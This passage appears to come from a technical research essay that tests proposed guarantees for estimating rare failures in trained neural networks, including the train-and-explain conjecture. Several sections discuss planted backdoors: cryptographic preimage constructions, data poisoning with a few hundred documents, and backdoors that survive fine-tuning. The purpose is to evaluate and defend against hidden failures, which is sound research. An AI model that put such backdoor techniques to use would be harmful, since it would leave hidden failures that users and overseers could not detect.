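A ratio-based loss is much more sensitive to the bad runs. If the ordinary networks fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ and G always outputs 10⁻⁹, the Itakura–Saito loss is zero on those networks and about a million on each bad one. Averaged over seeds, the loss is about 1, the same as if G overestimated every network's failure rate sixfold.

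The most direct remedy is to limit misses among the dangerous networks. For example, a guarantee could require G to report at least 10⁻⁴ for 95% of the networks whose failure probability is 10⁻³ or more. If G always answered zero, it would miss all of these networks. It could still pass by always answering 1, so the guarantee also needs to limit false alarms, such as by allowing G to report 10⁻⁴ or more for at most 1% of networks that fail on fewer than one in a million inputs.

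Such a guarantee is hard to test. An estimator would have to catch 59 dangerous networks out of 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. If ordinary training produces one dangerous network in a million runs, finding 59 would take about 59 million runs. In practice, researchers would have to plant the failures, as they do in auditing games, and then argue that failures from ordinary training are no harder to spot. That argument is the weak point, because nobody knows how to plant the failures of most concern.

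### An explanation that exists but nobody can find

In the train-and-explain conjecture, the explaining algorithm E may depend on the training algorithm T, so E can contain anything useful for that T, including secrets that nobody knows.

*Derivation.* Let T be a program with a 2k-bit string y written into its code. T ignores its seed and outputs the preimage network for y, which fails on input x when g(x) = y. If g(x\*) = y for some x\*, let E be the program that prints x\*. This E is short and fast, and G can use its output to confirm the failure. If no such x\* exists, let E be the equally simple program that prints "none". Either way, a correct E exists for this T. But anyone who could work out from T's code which program is correct could break the generator.

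In this case the statement is true but useless, and the same can happen with real data. Under the conjecture, the random choice of training examples is part of the seed, but the collection they are drawn from has to be part of T. An E that suits T may therefore contain a secret known only to the author of one document in that collection.

The random context doesn't prevent this, because one short key can help with every context. Suppose T's code contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and the network fails in context c on input x exactly when x² leaves remainder c when divided by N. About a quarter of all contexts have four failing inputs each, and almost all the others have none. Anyone with the two primes can quickly tell which kind a context is. Cryptographers assume that, without the primes, no efficient method can do much better than guess for about half of all contexts.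 An E that prints the primes satisfies the conjecture's requirements on length and time, and its explanation works for every c.

A stronger statement would put the search for E inside the promise:

- **Weak order:** for every T, there is an E that works.
- **Strong order:** there is one efficient procedure that turns the code of any T into an E that works.

If "works" means giving estimates within a factor of two, the strong order cannot hold for every T when pseudorandom generators exist. Otherwise, we could write a string of unknown origin into T as y, run the procedure and then E and G, and use the resulting estimate to break g as before.

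If "works" only means matching sampling, the preimage example no longer refutes the strong order. G can match sampling by always answering zero until the budget reaches about 2ᵏ runs, and with that many runs it can try every input. The claim survives this example only because the error measure is so loose that always answering zero is enough at smaller budgets.

A usable guarantee requires writing down one E and stating which training algorithms it covers. The Alignment Research Center aims for this in its work on two-layer networks, with a single E that covers every function the network might learn. The setting is narrow, but a solution would include an explicit E, whereas the general conjecture is only that such an E exists.

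Searching for E by computer could again produce trivial answers. In a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's random-network results, one commenter suggested using language models to evolve better estimators, but noted that this would be harder if the search also had to discover E. The commenter also worried that a rule such as "the expected output is the sum of the last layer's biases" might score well on random networks without reflecting any understanding of them. The reply was that an algorithm with very low error for its computing budget would probably contain useful insights, though this remained to be seen. A good score on random networks wouldn't show that the rule still works after training, which is what E is for.

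### A class with the failures defined out

An accuracy guarantee is easy to get if it covers only training processes that produce no failing networks. An estimator that always answers zero is accurate for all of those processes, but the guarantee is useless to anyone who doesn't already know whether their process is one of them.

Less obvious versions can be reasonable. Suppose a guarantee covers only preimage networks for which T draws y uniformly at random. An estimate of zero is then correct except with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The stronger claim that the network never fails is true just as often, so G contributes nothing. A buyer who supplied the random bits for y and checked that T used them still has the valuable assurance that almost certainly no input fails, but that assurance comes entirely from the check.

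A restricted guarantee doesn't help when nobody can check whether a training process belongs to the class it covers without already knowing whether the model has a hidden failure. "Training without hidden failures" is circular, as is a reference model that counts as clean only because it lacks the suspect model's failure. "Training on unpoisoned data" is better defined, but a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, and nobody can read billions of tokens to rule them out.

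The class can also be too wide. Gradient descent on a specially built network can imitate any efficient learner, so restricting the class to networks that gradient descent can produce leaves the problem as hard as the worst case. A useful class is narrower than this but still includes networks whose failure probabilities differ enough that no single estimate is accurate for all of them.

The preimage trainer that flips a fair coin is a small example of a class for which a restricted guarantee is informative. Any fixed answer is right for at most about half of its networks, whereas an estimator that reads the seed is right for almost all of them. Meeting the guarantee therefore shows that an estimator does more than give a fixed answer, even though the failures may be far too rare to matter.

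Explanations raise a similar worry. The Alignment Research Center argues that if G still does worse than sampling after reading the explanation π, then π must have left out some of the structure. Winer similarly says that when a simple argument turns out to be wrong, a more sophisticated one would account for the failure. If a "full explanation" just meant one that makes G accurate, no result could count against this view. The limits on π's length and E's running time prevent that. A network whose behaviour had no explanation within those limits would be a counterexample, although proving that no such explanation exists could be very difficult.

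### A guarantee for weights that nobody uses any more

Developers usually change a model after its main training run. They fine-tune it, customers fine-tune it again, and software may round the weights so that the model takes fewer resources to run. A guarantee for T(s, z) doesn't cover any of the resulting models unless it was written to include them.

In the preimage example, suppose E has recorded x\* and fine-tuning then changes one bit of y. The network no longer fails on x\*. The explanation still correctly describes how the old weights arose, but whether some other input now triggers the failure depends on details of g that we can't learn from x\*.

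We could try to extend the old estimate to the new network by measuring how often their outputs differ. If the original network fails with probability at most 10⁻⁹, and the new one gives a different output on a fraction d of inputs, the new network fails with probability at most 10⁻⁹ + d. If fine-tuning changes 2% of outputs, the bound is about 2%, and the 10⁻⁹ from the original guarantee is negligible. Showing by sampling that d is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion runs, which would be enough to test the new network directly.

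Fine-tuning can end the guarantee but leave the backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues can make a network immune to further gradient descent, and the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents often survived three more stages of clean training.

A better approach is to treat the original training and the fine-tuning as one longer process, and to keep recording throughout. The Alignment Research Center's plan to update π after each gradient step would allow this. The extra computation could be small. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens after training on 200 billion adds about 0.05% to the number of tokens, and E's work would grow by a similar share. But whoever does the fine-tuning needs the earlier explanation, which someone who downloads only the weights doesn't have. The guarantee also has to cover the new data, which may come from a less careful source.

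Changes in the inputs cause the same difficulty. The Alignment Research Center suggests representing realistic inputs with a generative model that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals, and treating this generator and the network as one large network. The explanation then describes both, so if the real inputs change, someone has to update the generator and its part of the explanation, even if the network hasn't changed.

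### Tests for a useful guarantee

A guarantee about rare failures is worth having if it passes the following tests:

1. **Constants:** no fixed answer, such as always zero, meets it at a computing budget that the developer can afford.
2. **Bad runs:** it limits how often the estimator misses a dangerous network, however rare such networks are.
3. **Construction:** someone can actually build every algorithm it mentions.
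4. **Coverage:** it covers some networks that fail, and people can check whether it covers theirs without first knowing the failure probability.
5. **Changes:** it can be extended to the model after fine-tuning.

In the table, the honest-seed and transcript guarantees both require an estimate within a factor of two for all but a share η of seeds. They differ in whether G is given the record of training. The reference-model guarantee is the bound p(θ) ≤ p(θ₀) + d, where θ₀ is the reference and d is how often the two models differ.

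| Test | Honest seed | Transcript | Train and explain | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | Passes if no single answer suits all but a share η of networks | Passes on the same condition | Fails below about 1/p runs | Zero is not a valid bound, but 1 always is, so d must be small |
| Bad runs | Fails if they are rarer than η | Fails if they are rarer than η | Fails, because it limits only average error | Passes if the reference is clean |
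| Construction | No known G for realistic training | Possible in the coin-flip example, unknown for realistic training | Not promised, since E may contain a secret | Passes, but measuring a small d takes as many runs as sampling |
| Coverage | Passes if T and z can produce failures and someone can verify T, z and the seed | Passes on the same conditions, if the record is genuine | Covers every T, but users must know that E ran honestly | Fails if "clean" only means free of this failure |
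| Changes | Needs a new guarantee for the longer process | Possible if recording continues and G handles the new stage | Possible if E keeps running | Passes with a new measurement of d |
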